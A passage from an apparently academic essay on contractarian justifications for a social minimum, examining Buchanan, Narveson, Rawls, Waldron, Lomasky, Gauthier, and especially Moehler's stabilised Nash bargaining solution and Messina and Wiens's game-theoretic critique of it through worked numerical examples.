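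As Lehning reports the argument, Buchanan now assumes that people in anarchy do not yet know how useful their abilities will be once they produce things together. They do know that any one of them can bring the whole system down by withdrawing cooperation. They predict that whoever does worst will withdraw if he gets less than he would under equal sharing. They therefore agree to unequal incomes only if everyone does better than under equal shares.

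For example, suppose equal sharing weakens the incentive to work, so the two parties produce only 70 units and get 35 each. Unequal pay raises the total to 100. A 70–30 split would leave the worse-off party with less than 35, so it would withdraw. It would stay if the split were 60–40.

This is a more promising way to justify a minimum than a transfer that merely beats the war payoff, but it has two weak points. A threat to withdraw below 35 units does not explain why the worse-off party should get 40 rather than 36, whereas the difference principle requires giving the worst-off as much as possible. The other parties must also believe the threat, even though the worse-off party expects far less from war than it already has. Buchanan acknowledges that the argument depends on the parties predicting that the least advantaged will withdraw and that their threats will work.

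### Peace without a duty to help

The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson starts from Hobbesian premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), he holds that self-interested people would agree only to leave one another's persons and property alone. The reasoning behind such a view is that rich and poor alike gain when others stop attacking them, but a duty to feed the hungry does not benefit everyone in the same way. Someone confident of always having enough would pay for it and get nothing back. If the contract has to be unanimous, one such person can block the duty. People remain free to give to charity or insure one another, but nobody may force the unwilling to contribute.

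Buchanan's poor producer is a problem for this view. If the weaker party can produce 15 units in peace and expects 10 from war, it gains from a promise of non-interference alone, and the stronger party does not need to offer more. If it can produce only 5, peace on those terms leaves it worse off than war. The weaker party then has no reason to accept a duty not to steal, by the same standard of mutual benefit that excludes a duty to help.

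Narveson could reply that real war leaves almost everybody with less than the poorest get in peacetime, as Hobbes believed. This is probably true of most people in most wars, so the stronger party can usually get peace without giving anything in return. But the reply does not work for someone who will starve under the peace, since war can hardly leave that person worse off.

### The strains of commitment

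The weaker party may accept an agreement and then not keep it. Rawls made this problem part of his case against utilitarianism. The parties in his original position choose principles for their society once and for all, from behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, their talents and their aims in life. They must not agree to anything they would find unbearable in practice. Waldron (2015), in *The Strains of Commitment*, quotes Rawls's requirement that they be able to honour their agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case".

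The principle of average utility, which favours whatever arrangement makes people best off on average, fails this test. It could impose severe deprivation on a few people so that others gain more, and a party has to consider that she may be one of the few. If she agreed knowing she could not bear this outcome, she would not be agreeing in good faith.

Waldron distinguishes the argument from the strains of commitment from the argument that the parties should choose by the maximin rule. He considers the maximin argument precarious, since it rests at worst on a bare stipulation that the parties are averse to risk, and at best on special claims about a once-in-a-lifetime bet. The strains of commitment concern whether a person can sincerely promise to live with the result, whatever the odds were.

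The two arguments can lead to different choices. When each party needs 40 units, both arguments favour a 60–40 division over a 70–30 one. When each needs only 25, maximin still favours the 60–40 division, because its worst share is larger. But a person who needs 25 can live on 30, so she can sincerely promise to accept the 70–30 division.

Jeremy Waldron had already used this point against Rawls in "John Rawls and the Social Minimum" (1986). According to Pomona College's course notes *Social minimum*, Rawls had compared his own principles with plain utilitarianism, while Waldron compared them with utilitarianism plus a guaranteed floor. Fear of losing gives the parties no reason to reject utilitarianism with a floor, since the floor prevents anyone from losing in the relevant sense. According to Pomona College's *Rawls and a social minimum*, Waldron argued that Rawls never explained why people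 would need the higher minimum of the difference principle to keep their commitment.

Waldron also has a positive argument from need. He thinks that below a certain level of deprivation, people cannot support or respect the institutions that keep them there if they can imagine a workable alternative. When enough people fall that low, the society loses its legitimacy and is in danger. He therefore sets the minimum above this level, which he thinks psychologists and sociologists should determine.

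Rawls answered in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that commitment can fail in two ways. People who get too little may rebel, or they may become cynical and withdraw from public life, no longer regarding the society's principles as their own. He accepted that a minimum covering essential needs could prevent rebellion but doubted that it could prevent withdrawal. He and Waldron disagree less than they seem to, because Waldron wanted his minimum to be high enough for everyone to feel like an active citizen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* likewise refers to what people need for a minimally decent life in their own society, which in a rich country is well above subsistence.

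A self-interested stronger party would care about the weaker party's cynicism if the 100 units depended on both parties' work and a cynical partner worked badly. Otherwise it would only have a reason to prevent rebellion, which might take much less than Waldron's minimum.

A contractarian may be able to use only part of this. A party that knows it will be the stronger can sincerely promise to accept 70 units, so the promise puts no strain on it. Without the ignorance and the requirement of good faith, only a practical point remains, that an agreement is worth little if the other side will break it. Hobbes made a similar point when he called a promise not to resist one's own death void. But a stronger party that knows the weaker one will eventually break the agreement could still prefer to sign it, hire guards and collect its 70 units for as long as possible.

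### A stake in the rules

Loren Lomasky argues for a guaranteed minimum without hiding any information from the parties. In *Persons, Rights, and the Moral Community* (1987), he describes people as pursuing projects that matter to them personally. They have reason to respect one another's rights because each needs the others' restraint to pursue his own projects. Someone who cannot survive while respecting other people's property gets nothing from this arrangement, and so has no reason to obey its rules. Lomasky concludes that people who cannot otherwise get the means to live have a claim to them against those with more than enough. He is a libertarian, like Narveson, but he thinks property rights have to include this exception if everyone is to have reason to respect them.

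The share that gives a party a stake in the rules may be below the need threshold, because a party with S-shaped preferences may do better to live on 30 units than to fight. It may also be above the threshold, since a party that expects 65 units from war has no stake in a peace that gives it 60, even though 60 units are more than it needs. If having no stake justifies a claim, it is hard to see why Lomasky should grant the claim of the hungry and refuse that of the powerful. He would presumably say that the powerful can live as peaceful people and the hungry cannot. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on what each needs rather than on what each could gain by breaking the rules.

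A selfish stronger party could also object that a person with no reason to obey may have no means of causing trouble. Lomasky's argument shows that such a person would not be irrational to steal, but it gives nobody else a selfish reason to feed him unless the theft might succeed.

### Bargains that begin with coercion

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier in effect replies to Buchanan's slave contract with a story about masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would seem to gain by avoiding the burdens of coercion. But once the slaves are free, they see no reason to keep serving. They accepted the terms only because of the coercion, which has ended. Gauthier concludes that a bargain struck from a coerced starting point will not last, because the coerced party has no reason to keep it.

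The division of 70 and 30 has the same difficulty, because it also rests on a threat. If the stronger party disarms after signing, the threat disappears and the weaker party can stop complying. If it stays armed, it has to maintain its army out of its 70 units. When the army takes more than 10 units, the stronger party would do better with a division of 60 and 40 that the weaker party kept willingly.

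Gauthier therefore uses a proviso adapted from John Locke to exclude from the starting point anything gained by making others worse off. To divide the gains from cooperation, he proposes the principle of minimax relative concession. A party's relative concession is the amount it gives up from the most it could have claimed, divided by the difference between that claim and its starting point. The parties choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

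The proviso protects people from force but does not guarantee that anyone's needs are met, so someone who can produce very little may need further protection. Suppose that without force the stronger party would produce 55 units alone and the weaker party 5, while together they can produce 100. The stronger party could claim at most 95 and the weaker at most 45, since neither would accept less than it could produce alone. If each gives up half of the 40 units between its claim and what it could produce alone, they end up with 75 and 25. The weaker party gets 5 units less than it did when both sides could threaten war. If they would instead have produced 35 and 25 alone, the division would be 55 and 45, and both would have enough.

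The most damaging charge against the theory was that its starting point is already moral. Moehler cites a 1993 essay by Goodin among the critiques showing that Gauthier's bargaining theory relies on substantial moral premises. The theory requires a party that could win 50 units by fighting to bargain as though it had no army, so a contractarian must give that party a selfish reason to do so. The story of the masters supplies one only where coercion takes many resources or is unreliable. If keeping the weaker party under threat uses up only 2 or 3 units, the stronger party gains by ignoring the proviso, and only a sense of fairness would stop it.

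Moehler reports that such criticisms led Gauthier in 1993 to abandon his own bargaining solution in favour of Nash's. This change alone did little to settle the dispute about coercion, because the two solutions give the same division when utility is linear, and a theorist can apply Nash's formula from a starting point that includes threats or one that excludes them. In 2013 Gauthier went further and rejected the original version of his social contract theory, but he also tried to revive minimax relative concession, under a new name, as a principle of distributive justice.

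### Where the arguments put the minimum

Of the earlier arguments, only Buchanan's original one and Gauthier's change where bargaining begins. Buchanan's starting point depends on what the weaker party could gain by fighting, and Gauthier's on what it could produce if left alone. Only Moehler's starting-point minimum ties the starting point to need.

| Argument | Who fears what | What the parties know | How high the minimum is | Outcome or starting point |
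|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavka | Everyone fears ending up destitute | Not which social position they will hold | Enough to avoid economic disaster | Outcome |
| Buchanan, 1975 | The better-off fear renewed conflict | Their own positions and roughly how strong everyone is | Whatever buys peace, which may be less than anyone needs | Starting point |
| Buchanan, 1976 | Everyone fears that the worst-off will withdraw | Not how useful their abilities will be | At least what equal sharing would provide | Outcome |
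| Narveson | Everyone fears attack | Their own positions | No minimum | Neither |
| Rawls | Everyone fears making a promise they could not keep | Neither their positions nor their talents | The most that the worst-off can have | Outcome |
| Waldron | Everyone fears making a promise they could not keep | Neither their positions nor their talents | Enough to meet needs and let people support their institutions | Outcome |
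| Lomasky | Owners have to fear people with no stake in the rules | Their own positions | Enough to live without breaking the rules | Outcome |
| Gauthier | The stronger party fears that a coerced bargain will collapse | Their own positions | No fixed level | Starting point |

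## The stabilised Nash bargaining solution

Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, responds to two objections to the Nash solution as a principle of justice: that it cannot keep cooperation stable among people who deal with one another repeatedly, and that its results conflict with our moral intuitions. To address the first, he proposes the stabilised Nash bargaining solution, which meets each party's basic needs before bargaining power affects the division. On the second, he claims only that the amended rule can serve as a principle of justice where people can reason solely from their own interests, not that it matches our intuitions in every case.

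In the 2010 article, Moehler argues that the parties in Rawls's original position would choose the rule over the difference principle, although Rawls had dismissed any division by threat advantage. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties do not know what they own or how strong they are, but they know that in real life they will own something and have some strength. Moehler thinks that once its needs are safe, a rational party would want to be free to defend its interests as far as its real capacities allow. The rest of Rawls's theory, including equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, could stay in place. Moehler expects the result to resemble a minimal welfare state, which is much less than Rawls wanted.

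A contractarian cannot rely on this defence, because the original position already treats the parties as moral equals. Moehler himself later classed it as a moral justification and pointed to a non-moral one he had published in 2012, which uses no veil of ignorance. His book *Minimal Morality* (2018) builds a full theory around the non-moral argument.

### When shared morality runs out

The theory has two levels. As long as the members of a society agree on moral rules, Moehler wants them to live by those rules, because rules that developed within a society best suit its traditions and circumstances. He calls this agreement the first contract. If both parties in the example belonged to a religion with a rule of equal division, they should take 50 units each, and the stabilised Nash solution would not apply.

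The second contract covers the last-resort conflicts described earlier. The parties still all want lasting peace, and Moehler thinks this is enough to justify a single rule. This justification would not persuade someone who would rather fight than give up a favourite moral principle. As Messina and Wiens point out, Moehler excludes such people from the theory. This is a serious limitation, since they probably cause some of the worst conflicts.

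Moehler describes the remaining problem as a "peace game". Each party chooses a principle for resolving such conflicts, without further talks or any way to make binding promises. If they choose the same principle, they have peace; otherwise, they fight. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by matching the other.

In this setting, the rule cannot depend on who owned what first or who wronged whom, since the parties have already argued about such things without reaching agreement. It has to apply to all rational agents alike. Moehler also insists that it be unique, because it is the last thing the parties have left to agree on. He does not require this of ordinary morality, where different societies can have different rules.

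### How prudent agents choose a rule

Moehler models the prudent agent, *homo prudens*, as someone who looks ahead and values staying alive and the gains from long-term cooperation more than holding out in any particular conflict. The agent may envy or hate its opponent. The model excludes only goodwill, which might already have settled the dispute.

*Homo prudens* seems close to giving survival lexical priority, but Messina and Wiens note that it satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which lexical priorities violate. So it must be willing to run some risk of war, perhaps a tiny one, for a large enough gain. A stronger party with linear utility would move from 70 units to 60 only if it thought that refusing carried at least an even chance of war, because an even chance of 70 or 50 is worth 60 to it. *Homo prudens* would presumably give up the 10 units at a much smaller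 risk, but Moehler doesn't say how small.

These agents choose a rule in what Moehler calls the "empathetic contractor" situation. They reason prudently, but they know that the people who will live under the rule, including their own real-world selves, may not. They have to imagine how such people will behave, including the worst case, someone like Hobbes's Foole, a character in *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. The agents also choose under a veil of uncertainty, which hides only what real people also don't know, such as whether they will be the stronger side in every future conflict.

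In Moehler's account, any rule must meet two conditions. First, it must reflect the parties' bargaining power, because real people will press their advantages in each conflict and a rule that ignored their strength would not last. Moehler takes the standard Nash solution to meet this condition. Second, the settlement must start by ensuring that each party can stay alive and meet its basic needs, provided that the goods in dispute suffice.

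Moehler bases the condition about need on Hobbes's concern with certainty. On his reading, Hobbes rejects democracy mainly because it keeps the peace only in favourable circumstances. Moehler holds moral rules to the same standard, so a rule that usually keeps the peace is not good enough if it leaves someone without the means to live. He also thinks the condition repairs a weakness in *Leviathan*. Hobbes's subjects give the sovereign both the power to punish them and the right to choose their rules, so the sovereign may impose rules that some of them have no prudent reason to accept. Moehler's agents keep that right and can refuse any rule that puts their survival at risk.

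In the example, the two conditions conflict. Bargaining power alone gives the weaker party 30 units, and it needs 40. Moehler puts need first, because agents who may one day be the weaker party will not join a society that might let them starve. But a real stronger party that presses every advantage will also contest the minimum. The theory seems to need people who are too opportunistic to obey a rule that ignores their strength, but prudent enough to accept a limit on it. Moehler replies that the limit is no stricter than peace requires, so anyone who breaks it endangers the peace they want.

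Moehler calls this rule the weak principle of universalization. In a conflict, a party may pursue its own interests only if its opponents can start from their minimum standard of living, if there are enough goods for this, and can pursue their interests above that level according to their bargaining power. The name alludes to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Moehler's principle is weaker because it gives reasons only to people who want lasting peace, and only in conflicts that nothing else can settle. Within those limits, it applies to everyone alike, and he thinks it gets from Hobbes's premises to something close to Kant's conclusion.

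Kavka's insurance argument is similar, although Moehler does not need its special assumptions about ignorance, disaster avoidance and economic welfare. Moehler's agents are still partly ignorant, since a landowner in his choice situation may know that she owns land but not whether she will win every future dispute about it. The larger difference is that Kavka's agents want to avoid becoming destitute, whereas *homo prudens* also has to worry about what other destitute people might do.

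### Applying the rule

For two parties, the stabilised Nash solution has three steps:

1. Compare each party's war payoff with its need threshold.
2. Wherever the war payoff is lower, replace it with the threshold.
3. Apply the standard Nash solution from the new starting points.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the war payoffs, and m₁ and m₂ the need thresholds. The new starting points are

r₁ = max(d₁, m₁) and r₂ = max(d₂, m₂).

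With linear utility, each party then receives its new starting point plus half of what is left, which in the example gives the 55 and 45 calculated earlier. Each unit added to the weaker party's starting point adds half a unit to its final share, so raising that starting point by 30 reduces the stronger party's final share by 15. Messina and Wiens read the adjustment differently, and on their reading the stronger party loses the full 30. Since a new starting point is never lower than the war payoff, neither party can end up with less than it expects from war.

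Moehler describes the new starting points as the levels of utility that people must reach in the short run to have any interest in stable long-term cooperation. Nash's proof still holds when these points replace the war payoffs. The solution also doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, because each party's minimum depends only on its own needs. Some rival solutions require such comparisons, which people who share no standards would find hard to make.

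Choosing Nash's formula over the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes no difference here, because utility is linear, but it could matter in larger groups. Moehler cites the economist H. Peyton Young, who argues that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is inconsistent when more than two parties bargain. Roughly, if some members of a group took their shares and left, the others could apply the same solution to what remained and get different shares from before. A rule of last resort should probably not reopen a settlement this way.

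The stabilised rule gives quite different results depending on what war would do to each side. In every case in the table, there are 100 units to divide and each party needs 40.

| War payoffs | Standard Nash division | New starting points | Stabilised division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 42 | 53 and 47 | 48 and 42 | 53 and 47 |
| 50 and 10 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 40 | 55 and 45 |
| 25 and 5 | 60 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 |
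| 65 and 10 | 77.5 and 22.5 | 65 and 40 | None possible |

The rule changes nothing if war would leave both parties with enough, but if war would leave both destitute, it divides the goods equally despite the stronger party's military advantage of 20 units. This fits awkwardly with a principle that gives each party a share according to its bargaining power above the minimum. On the direct calculation, with linear utility, strength affects a party's share only if war would leave that party with more than it needs. In this case, the standard division already gave the weaker party the 40 units it needs, so the extra 10 units do nothing for its survival.

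In the last row, there are enough goods to meet both parties' needs, but not enough to give the weaker party 40 units and the stronger party the 65 it expects from war. Moehler applies the minimum only if the goods permit it, and it is unclear whether they do here. If this condition requires only that the 100 units cover two thresholds of 40, the minimum applies, and the stronger party would rather fight. If it also requires that both parties still gain from peace, the minimum does not apply, and the weaker party gets 22.5 units although there is enough for everyone. For the simpler case in which the goods cannot bring both parties to their thresholds, Moehler's 2010 version uses the standard Nash solution, while in a later version the principle does not apply at all.

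To use the rule, the parties also need to know what each side needs and how it would fare in a war. Moehler (2010) admits that a minimum standard of living is a vague idea. He assumes that the members of a society will agree on what it includes and how to measure it, and that parties to a conflict will accept the disagreement point as a basis for settling. These are strong assumptions about people who could not agree on anything else. The parties also have a motive to exaggerate their needs. If the weaker party convinced everyone that it needed 50 units, its starting point would rise to 50, and it would end up with 50 instead of 45. An outcome minimum would give it an even stronger motive, because its share would rise from 40 to 50.

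### Why the weaker party should share in the gains

A rule that guaranteed only a minimum outcome would give a 60–40 division, which would leave the stronger party with more than Moehler's principle does. Since Moehler claims that his principle restricts people no more than peace requires, he has to show that a 60–40 division would not be enough to secure peace.

His worry that the weakest might never rise above subsistence shows up when the economy grows, rather than in a single division. Suppose that after some years of peace there are 200 units to divide. The stronger party has spent part of its growing wealth on weapons and now expects 140 units from war, while the weaker party still expects 10. The standard Nash division is 165 and 35. An outcome minimum raises the weaker party's share to 40, the same as it had when there were only 100 units. Under the stabilised rule, the parties start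 from 140 and 40 and end with 150 and 50, so the weaker party gets something from the growth.

If the stronger party's war payoff had stayed at 50, the weaker party would not need this protection, because the standard solution alone would give it 80 of the 200 units. So an outcome minimum keeps people at subsistence only if growth makes the strong much more dangerous without doing the same for the weak, which can happen but isn't inevitable.

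Moehler appeals to Hobbes's ninth law of nature to show that prudent agents would reject such an arrangement. Hobbes argues there that because some people will make peace only on equal terms, others should acknowledge them as equals even if nature has made them unequal. The argument therefore works even if the weaker party is mistaken about its strength, as long as it believes it is an equal and is willing to stay out of the agreement until the others treat it as one.

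Moehler expects the strong to take more of the gains from cooperation, and claims only that nobody would join a society whose rules might shut them out of those gains completely. This is one possible reading of Hobbes's ninth law, but the law could equally support a 50–50 division, which is the most obvious meaning of equal terms when people divide goods. The law might also have nothing to do with shares. Hobbes presents it as a law against pride, and his tenth law applies it to rights, forbidding anyone to keep a right that he would deny to others, so a party could have equal rights and still get 40 units out of 100.

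It is also debatable whether a 60–40 division shuts the weaker party out. Peace saves 40 units that war would destroy, of which the weaker party gains 30 and the stronger party only 10. Moehler can say that the weaker party gets no share of the gains only if he measures them from the need threshold rather than from the war outcome. His distinction between survival and prosperity gives him a reason to do so. But the stronger party might reply that it has already provided for the weaker party's survival and that this should be taken into account.

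The ninth law gives the starting-point minimum some support, but mostly as a claim about psychology. People may well fight for a share in prosperity even when they have enough to live on. If so, they do it because they resent exclusion, and the size of the share that will satisfy them depends on how they see themselves rather than on what they need. There is no particular reason to think that 45 units will satisfy them when 40 would not.

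### Does the Nash solution already take account of need?

Nash's formula uses the parties' utilities, so if need matters to them, it should already affect the result. The amendment might then count the same need twice, depending on what the parties want and what kinds of agreement they can make.

Suppose first that the weaker party has strict threshold preferences, the stronger party has linear utility, and they can agree only on fixed divisions. As shown earlier, the standard solution then gives 60 and 40, so an outcome minimum would be redundant.

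A starting-point minimum makes no difference to this party either, because it has no reason to bargain for more than 40 units. The weaker party gets the extra 5 units in the 55–45 division only if it cares about having more than it needs.

When the parties bargain over lotteries, the weaker party's chance of survival under the agreement is ⅝ + ½p, where p is its chance of getting 40 units in war. In the earlier calculation, p was 1 in 4, so the agreement gave it a 3 in 4 chance. If war instead always brought it 10 units, p would be zero and the agreement would give it only a 5 in 8 chance.

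The lottery is unstable only if the weaker party could win something by fighting. A loser with no chance in war has no reason to break the agreement, so the lottery would be stable even if that loser will starve in peace.

Bargaining theorists usually allow mixtures of agreements because they assume that the parties can commit themselves. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017), which compares the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, assumes that players can mix outcomes by playing repeatedly under binding contracts. But the parties in Moehler's peace game cannot bind themselves, and playing repeatedly doesn't help someone who needs food every year, since three years with 40 units and one with nothing still end in starvation.

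It is therefore reasonable to exclude lotteries from the peace game, but this weakens the case for Nash's formula. His proof uses lotteries over agreements to show that no other agreement can be the solution. Fixed divisions can replace these lotteries when utility is linear, because a sure 50 units is then worth as much as an even chance of 40 or 60, but they cannot when the parties have threshold preferences. The parties can still pick the division with the largest product of gains, but Nash's axioms no longer prove that rational parties would do so.

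The result changes again if the stronger party has the same preferences as the weaker one, as it presumably should if *homo prudens* is a model of both. With strict threshold preferences on both sides, the standard solution permits any division from 60–40 to 40–60. Each party then has everything it wants, so no lottery can improve on the division. Nash's original formula would therefore give an outcome minimum to two agents who cared only about survival, with or without lotteries, but it would not determine how they divide the rest.

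A more realistic weaker party wants to survive and also wants more than bare survival. Suppose it gets nothing of value from a share below 40 units. Reaching 40 is worth K to it, and each further unit is worth 1. War gives it a 1 in 4 chance of 40 units, which is worth K/4. If the stronger party has linear utility and the parties can agree only on fixed divisions, the standard solution chooses the weaker party's share y, between 40 and 50, to maximise

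(50 − y)(¾K + y − 40).

The maximum is at y = 45 − ⅜K, or at 40 if this formula gives a smaller number. The weaker party gets 42 if survival is worth as much to it as 8 further units, and 40 if survival is worth more than about 13. Wanting survival more reduces what it receives beyond survival, because an agreement at 40 already gives it most of what it wants and it can't credibly risk that agreement for more.

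The stabilised rule removes this disadvantage. Once the weaker party starts from 40 units, the value of survival drops out of the calculation, and the parties choose y to maximise (50 − y)(y − 40), which gives y = 45 however large K is. So the starting-point minimum still matters even when utility already reflects need, because it prevents the stronger party from using the weaker party's fear of death to get better terms on everything else.

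This may be the best argument for the rule, but it does not answer Messina and Wiens's objection that a party with enough to live on has no reason to fight over its starting point.

### McClennen's more equal division

Edward McClennen thought the standard theory went wrong at an earlier stage. In *Rational cooperation*, McClennen (2012) objects that it bases cooperation on ideas that belong to non-cooperative behavior. In the example, two parties who have decided to cooperate still divide the goods according to how well each would have done by fighting. Under his alternative, full cooperation, the parties consider all the agreements that waste nothing and leave both better off than no agreement would, and choose the most equal one. McClennen regards the result as essentially a version of Rawls's justice as fairness, derived without a veil of ignorance.

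McClennen's rule gives the stronger party 51 units and the weaker party 49, which is the most equal division in whole units that still leaves the stronger party better off than war, where it would get 50. The stronger party therefore gains 1 of the 40 units that peace saves, compared with 5 under the stabilised rule and 20 under the standard one.

Moehler replies that people who accept this are "reasonable" in Rawls's sense: they want to cooperate on fair terms, and their moral commitments limit their pursuit of their own interests. McClennen rejects Rawls's distinction between the rational and the reasonable, so he would not accept this description. But Moehler seems right that a purely selfish stronger party would need a further reason to give up nearly all of its gains. It might accept 51 units if the only alternative were war, but it would have no reason to choose that division when it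 could get 55 or 70 just as peacefully.

The stronger party could make a similar complaint about Moehler's rule, which also replaces what the weaker party would get from fighting with something better. Moehler defends the replacement on the grounds that it serves everyone's interest in peace. He argues that once prudence has secured the minimum, the stabilised solution can meet McClennen's criticisms of the Nash solution without assuming that anybody cares about fairness.

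McClennen's rule gives a more equal division than Moehler's in the example, but it does not guarantee that anyone's needs are met. If the stronger party expected 65 units from war, the most equal whole-unit division it would still prefer to fighting would be 66 to 34. The weaker party would then be 6 units short of what it needs, even though the parties had cooperated fully in McClennen's sense.

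## Would self-interested agents choose the minimum?

Moehler claims that following the weak principle of universalization is the only rational strategy in the peace game. He argues for this informally and uses game theory only as a heuristic. Messina and Wiens built a formal model of the argument to find out what it requires. They conclude that rational agents could keep the peace under infinitely many other rules, and that a selfish stronger party has no reason to accept Moehler's rule in place of the standard Nash solution. Their case for the first conclusion is strong, but their case for the second depends on how they calculate the guarantee and on what they assume the stronger party wants.

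### The peace game as a formal model

Messina and Wiens treat each conflict as one round of the peace game, in which the parties fight unless they choose the same rule. They take the options from Moehler, who compares his own rule with two others, which give everything to one party or the other. The table applies the example's figures to their model, using 55 and 45 for Moehler's rule. Each cell lists the stronger party's payoff first.

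| | Weaker party chooses "all to the stronger" | Weaker party chooses "all to the weaker" | Weaker party chooses Moehler's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger party chooses "all to the stronger" | 100, 0 | 50, 10 | 50, 10 |
| Stronger party chooses "all to the weaker" | 50, 10 | 0, 100 | 50, 10 |
| Stronger party chooses Moehler's rule | 50, 10 | 50, 10 | 55, 45 |

The parties play this game repeatedly, with the same goods and war payoffs each time. Messina and Wiens look for subgame perfect equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only its own strategy at any stage, whatever has happened before. At first they follow Moehler in considering only unconditional strategies, where a party chooses the same rule in every conflict regardless of the past. That leaves nine combinations, one for each cell of the table.

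If both parties always follow Moehler's rule, they are in equilibrium. A stronger party that departed from the rule once would get 50 units instead of 55 and gain nothing later, and a weaker party that did so would get 10 instead of 45.

However, permanent war is also an equilibrium. If the weaker party always demands everything, the stronger party fights, because it gets 50 units by fighting and nothing by giving in. If the stronger party always demands everything, the weaker party also fights, because it prefers 10 units to nothing. Moehler could avoid this result by assuming that agents would rather have nothing than go to war. But then surrender would also be an equilibrium, because each party would give in if it expected the other to demand everything.

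Messina and Wiens offer Moehler a better solution. As long as war is better than getting nothing, neither party would choose the rule that gives everything to the other. A party that demands everything will therefore certainly end up at war. If it chooses Moehler's rule instead, it does no worse, and it gets peace if the other party chooses the same rule. Permanent war is still technically an equilibrium, but prudent agents could reasonably expect one another to avoid it. Moehler's conclusion is therefore plausible if these three rules are the only options.

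### Too many ways to keep the peace

Rational parties are not limited to three rules. Messina and Wiens add rules that give each party a fixed fraction of the goods. Suppose a rule gives the stronger party 60% and the weaker party 40%. If the other party follows it, the stronger party gets 60 units by following it and 50 otherwise, while the weaker party gets 40 by following it and 10 otherwise. The same reasoning applies to every division that gives the stronger party more than 50 units and the weaker party more than 10, so there are infinitely many peaceful equilibria. Moehler cannot exclude these rules as disguised moral ideals, because they contain no claim about what anyone deserves.

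The parties have still more options if they can respond to what happened in earlier conflicts. According to the folk theorem, patient players in an indefinitely repeated game can sustain almost any feasible average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the others' opposition. In this game, that means more than its war payoff. For example, the stronger party could take everything in three conflicts out of five and the weaker party in the other two, which gives them 60 and 40 units on average. If either breaks the pattern, they fight in every later conflict. This threat is credible because permanent war is an equilibrium.

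Moehler replies that the folk theorem does not describe the kind of interaction he has in mind. He seems right about the pattern just described, since a weaker party that gets nothing in three conflicts out of five may not survive to receive its gains from the others. But his reply does not affect the fixed divisions, which involve no averaging and would be equilibria even if the parties had only one conflict.

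Need does narrow the range of possible divisions. If the weaker party cannot survive on less than 40 units, a lasting peace has to give it at least that much. The stronger party will not accept less than 50. That leaves every division from 50–50 to 60–40. Moehler's 55–45 is in the middle of this range, but the parties could also live in peace at 52–48 or 59–41.

Moehler would exclude most of these divisions because they ignore bargaining power. Messina and Wiens answer that he confuses identifying equilibria with selecting one. Identifying an equilibrium means asking whether each party is doing the best it can given what the other is doing, while selecting one means asking why the parties would expect each other to play that equilibrium rather than another.

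If a rule gives one party ⅜ of the goods and the Nash solution would give it ¾, that party would much prefer the Nash solution. But if it believes that its opponent will follow the ⅜ rule, and ⅜ of the goods is better for it than war, its best choice is to follow the rule too. It cannot hold out for better terms, because in the peace game nobody makes or rejects offers.

Bargaining power might still help the parties select an equilibrium. In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate on "focal points", options that stand out to everyone. If both parties know how strong they are and expect each other to notice it, a division that reflects their strength might stand out, but an equal division might stand out more. Messina and Wiens add that Moehler's agents may disagree about whether his rule is also the correct moral principle, and that he expects them to ignore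 this disagreement and follow the rule for prudential reasons. If they can do that for his rule, they should be able to do it for other moral principles.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's well-known criterion for selecting equilibria favours the Nash solution. They proposed that players who are unsure what others will do should choose the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, which is roughly the safer one to aim for. Suppose the parties have to choose between the standard Nash division of 70–30 and Moehler's 55–45, and they fight if they choose differently. The stronger party does better by choosing the Nash division if it thinks the weaker party is more than 20% likely to choose it too. The weaker party does better by choosing Moehler's division unless it thinks the stronger party is at least 64% likely to choose the Nash division.

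The risk-dominant division is the one with the largest product of the two parties' losses from failing to match each other. This product is 20 × 20 = 400 for the Nash division and 5 × 35 = 175 for Moehler's. Nash's formula selects the division with the largest such product, so his solution is risk-dominant over every other division.

With linear utility, then, this criterion supports Moehler's view that bargaining power matters and counts against his view that need comes first. But if the weaker party has strict threshold preferences and a 1 in 4 chance of winning 40 units in war, it would rather fight than accept 30 units, so the 70–30 division is no longer an equilibrium. The criterion then selects 60–40 among fixed divisions. Agents who cared enough about need might therefore settle on an outcome minimum, but this gives them no reason to also adopt a starting-point minimum.

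### Would the stronger party pay?

Messina and Wiens also reject the claim that prudent agents might prefer Moehler's rule to the standard Nash solution even if his rule is not uniquely rational. Their objection extends beyond the cases already discussed, in which the Nash division covers the weaker party's needs.

The threat of war seems more serious if the Nash division leaves the weaker party short. With linear utility, the weaker party would still lose by fighting, but threatening to fight can be worthwhile if the other side gives in. The paper therefore assumes for the sake of argument that the weaker party will fight unless it gets Moehler's rule, and concludes that the stronger party still should not give in.

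To calculate what the rule would cost, they need to decide where the weaker party's missing units come from. The stronger party could hardly supply all 30 from its war payoff of 50, because it would then have only 20 and fall below its own threshold. They therefore take the units from the goods in dispute. Let m be the need threshold and s the weaker party's shortfall, m − d₂. On their reading, the parties set aside s units for the weaker party and then bargain over the remaining V − s, with the weaker party's disagreement payoff raised to m. The stronger party's share x maximises

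(x − d₁)(V − s − x − m).

In the example, the parties set aside 30 units and bargain over the other 70. The expression becomes (x − 50)(30 − x), which has its maximum at x = 40. The stronger party gets 40 units, and the weaker party gets the remaining 30 plus the 30 set aside for it, for a total of 60. Compared with the Nash division, the stronger party loses the whole shortfall of 30 units. It would rather fight, since it expects 50 units from war.

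This result does not depend on the particular figures. Under the standard Nash solution, each party gains half of the surplus that peace creates, so the weaker party still falls short of its needs if its shortfall is larger than half the surplus. Half the surplus is also all that the stronger party gains from peace. If the stronger party must give up an amount equal to the full shortfall to provide the guarantee, it loses more than it gains from peace whenever the weaker party needs the guarantee. In the example, the shortfall is 30 units and half the surplus is 20.

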